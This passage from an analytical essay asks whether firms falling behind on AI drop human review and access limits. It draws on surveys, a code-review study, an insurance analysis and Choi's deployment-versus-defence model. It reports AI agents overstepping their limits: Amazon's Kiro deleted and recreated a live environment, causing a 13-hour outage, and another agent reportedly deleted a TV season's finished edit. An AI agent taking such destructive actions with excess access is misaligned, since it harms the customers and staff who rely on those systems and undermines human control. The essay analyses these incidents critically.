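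The figures suggest that leaders remove some human checks and add other controls. According to PwC, the board at leading companies sets general rules and reviews only the riskiest work, while teams follow standard templates and quick checkpoints for routine uses. An insurer run this way might let its AI system pay small claims on its own but require the board's approval before the system could reject any. People would make fewer decisions than before, but the insurer might be no less safe.

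However, PwC's percentages do not show whether the companies that automated decisions are the same ones that added controls. At least 20 percent of leaders must have done both, because 56 and 64 percent add up to 120. Among the other companies, the 20 percent that automated many decisions and the 39 percent with a framework may not overlap. If so, the companies that automated many decisions did so without a framework, and they could be the laggards that the claim describes.

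The survey cannot show what caused the difference either. Good controls may have helped the leaders earn more from AI, or companies that were already earning more may have been able to afford a governance board. The same executive also rated the company's gains and its controls, so an optimistic executive would have raised the company's scores on both. That could be why leaders reported better results than other companies on almost everything PwC asked about.

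A count of accidents would be misleading here too. If the leaders are the top fifth of the sample, about 136 leaders and 195 other companies reported a large increase in automated decisions. Even if these companies all had the same accident rate, 59 percent of the accidents would happen at companies behind the leaders.

A better test would be to follow the same companies for several years and record both their market position and the checks they removed. Such data are hard to find. The survey by Yotzov and colleagues reached nearly 6,000 firms, but its main results concern productivity and jobs. Financial regulators are well placed to collect the data because they already know each bank's or insurer's market share and can require answers. In their 2023 survey, Canadian regulators asked insurers where they used AI. Asking every year which decisions still needed a person's approval would show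 whether laggards dropped the requirement first.

### Twice as much code to review

One software company let researchers closely track a control as output rose. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each completed per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

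The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from about 21 a month to 44, and the total roughly tripled because more people were also writing code. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had twice as much code to check.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
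| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Suppose the company had handled 1,000 pull requests a month before the order, about 110 of them without human review. By the end it would have handled 3,100 a month, about 990 of them without human review, nine times as many as before. Reviewers would also have written comments on about 650 a month, up from 390. They were doing more work than before, but the amount of code was growing faster.

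The company later began approving some changes automatically, but changes it labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month. The loss of human review therefore seems to have affected all the code, not only the code written by AI.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, in which case the company replaced a control more than it relaxed one. But these measures cover only problems that someone noticed and fixed in the code, so they would have missed Knight Capital's faulty code, which lay dormant for seven years.

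The company is not a clear example of a firm that has fallen behind. He and colleagues describe it as "AI-forward", and it put no limit on what engineers could spend on AI tools. Its engineers were trying to meet a target set by their own management, and the study does not compare the company with its competitors. The case only partly passes the third test, because the company relaxed human review to meet a higher output target, but nothing links that target to a rival's lead.

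Other evidence suggests that the volume of code is enough to weaken human review, whether a company is ahead or behind. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. The human review rate stayed at about 80 percent for pull requests with no sign of AI involvement and was typically about 8 points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared after adjustment for who wrote the pull requests, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for the difference.

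Contributors whom the study calls fleet operators had the lowest rate of human review, below 30 percent. This figure is not directly comparable with the 80 percent, because humans reviewed only about half of these contributors' changes in early 2024, before such tools were in use. Their rate has fallen by at least 20 points since then.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that only 1 percent of the developers it studied had no experience of using AI in code review. Interviews suggested that developers turned to AI because they had more code to review. If nearly all developers are adopting AI for that reason, whether a firm is ahead or behind probably has little to do with it.

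### Amazon's agents and their permissions

Access limits matter most when an agent can act without asking. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Sukwoong Choi, 2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 74 percent of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than they needed. Only 22 percent applied their access rules consistently. At these rates, many leading companies must have the same weakness. Choi also cites an IBM finding that 97 percent of organisations with an AI-related security incident lacked proper access controls for AI. That figure is less informative than it seems because it excludes organisations that had no incident, which may also have lacked the controls.

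The best-documented accident happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business and the largest company in its market. In December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a live system that customers used to track their spending. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours, according to four people who spoke to the Financial Times, as summarised by The Decoder.

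Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes. Gizmodo reports that Kiro had the permissions of an engineer with unusually broad access, so it could make changes without approval. A senior employee quoted by The Stack called this outage and another "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could have happened with any tool. It adds that the fault affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon calls the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false", according to Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*. But its explanation of the December fault describes a failed safety control, since access limits exist to contain this kind of mistake. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

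Amazon was in a hurry to use AI. It wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked their progress closely, according to the February 2026 Financial Times report *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. But Amazon says it wanted employees and customers to benefit from greater efficiency, and there is no public sign that it loosened Kiro's permissions to compete with another tool.

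A larger dispute followed in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in a week, one of which kept customers from checking out for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, until someone deleted the reference. The executive in charge wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site.

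Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent took from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. The company also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI.

According to the executive, Amazon had not finished building these safeguards. That would count as relaxing a control only if Amazon's competitors already had them. Amazon had recently passed Walmart to become the largest US company by revenue, so this is another case of a leading company with incomplete controls. Amazon had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October, which may have left fewer people to check changes, though Roytburg does not report that this caused the failures.

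Smaller organisations have accidents too. In October 2026 an AI agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a whole season of a Swedish reality competition show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server and that months of work were lost. An agent with permission to read the files but not delete them could not have done this. Setting that limit would have taken the producers almost no time, so a wish to catch up with other producers would be a poor explanation for its absence.

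### Why better controls can lead to wider use

Some controls let a company use AI more. Choi, who is not the Choi of the early-release model, shows this with a model of a single company that decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on defending it. Its profit is

(*θ* + *μ*)*α* − *α*²/2 − [*α*/(*α* + *d*)] × *λαθ* − *d*

Here *α* is how widely the company deploys AI, *d* is its spending on defence, *θ* is the AI's capability and *μ* is how ready the company is to use it. The fraction in square brackets is the chance of a security breach, and *λαθ* is the damage a breach would do. *λ* depends on how well the company contains a breach. For an insurer, it is high if an intruder who gets into the claims system can also reach payroll and medical records, and low if the insurer keeps these systems apart.

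When *λθ* is above 1, it pays to spend something on defence, and the company does best by choosing

*α* = *θ* + *μ* + 1 − 2√(*λθ*)

Better containment lowers *λ* and so raises *α*. In the table, *θ* and *μ* are both 2. Choi bases *λ* on the average cost of a data breach in each industry.

| Industry | *λ* | Best level of deployment | Profit | Expected loss from breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
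| Financial services | 1.25 | 1.84 | 1.69 | 2.91 |
| Retail | 0.71 | 2.62 | 3.42 | 3.12 |

These figures are illustrations, not measurements. A healthcare company that lowered its *λ* from 2 to 1.25 by improving containment would deploy 84 percent more AI and more than triple its profit. If this is right, a company that has fallen behind and wants to catch up should strengthen its access limits instead of dropping them.

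The last column, which follows from Choi's formulas, shows that the company's total expected loss rises from 2 to 2.91. Each use of AI becomes safer, but the company adds enough new uses to outweigh this. The company still gains because its profits rise by more, but its customers may not gain if some of the harm falls on them.

Containment also takes years to build, so Choi treats *λ* as fixed in the short run. A company under pressure to show results this quarter must choose between using less AI and accepting more risk. In the model, better AI can make a company with weak containment worse off, because Choi assumes that companies give more capable systems wider access. The company in the financial services row would make a profit of 1.76 if it kept an older system with a capability of 0.5, but 1.69 if it upgraded to a capability of 2. It would therefore stay behind on purpose and avoid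 the extra risk, as in the explanation that laggards wait and learn.

That choice could easily change, because upgrading would reduce the company's profit by only 4 percent. If the company would lose more than that to competitors by keeping the older system, upgrading before the containment was ready would be more profitable. Choi's model has no competitors, but he notes that rivalry could push companies to adopt the newest systems anyway and increase everyone's exposure to attack.

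### What liability and insurance change

A company takes more care if it has to pay for the harm it does to others. Suppose a breach at the financial company hurts outsiders as much as it hurts the company. Making the company pay for both would double *λ* from 1.25 to 2.5. The company would then cut its deployment from 1.84 to 0.53 and more than double its spending on defence for each unit of AI it used.

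This works only if the company can pay. Suppose the mid-sized insurer would save $2 million a year by dropping human review, but would add 5 percentage points to its yearly chance of losing a $100 million lawsuit. The expected cost is $5 million a year, so a company with plenty of money should keep the review. A company with only $30 million can't lose more than that, so its expected cost is $1.5 million. That is less than the saving, which gives it a reason to drop the review. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, and a small laggard is more likely to be one than a rich leader.

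Liability insurance can worsen or solve this problem. If a policy covers the whole $100 million and the premium is the same for everyone, the company bears none of the extra risk and will drop the review. If the premium rises by $5 million when the review stops, the company will keep it, even if it has only $30 million. The second policy works only if the insurer can tell whether people still review the claims, which is one reason logging matters.

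*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls the first effect moral hazard and examines when the second outweighs it. Besides adjusting premiums, insurers can leave part of each loss with the customer, inspect its practices, require particular controls, or refuse to pay after gross negligence. The article, whose author works for a company that insures AI risks, concludes that insurance reduces harm most when accidents are catastrophic and hurt people other than the firm's customers. Customers can punish a firm for smaller failures by leaving.

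Competition can also weaken this restraint. Some insurers have charged too little for risk to win market share, and others have accepted paperwork as proof of safety. A firm that has fallen behind and dropped its human review could then look for an insurer that asks few questions.

A provider that did ask would collect data that are now hard to find: which controls each customer had when it first applied, which ones it still had at each renewal, and which customers later had accidents. Comparing those records with the customers' market shares would show whether the firms that fell behind were the first to give up their controls.
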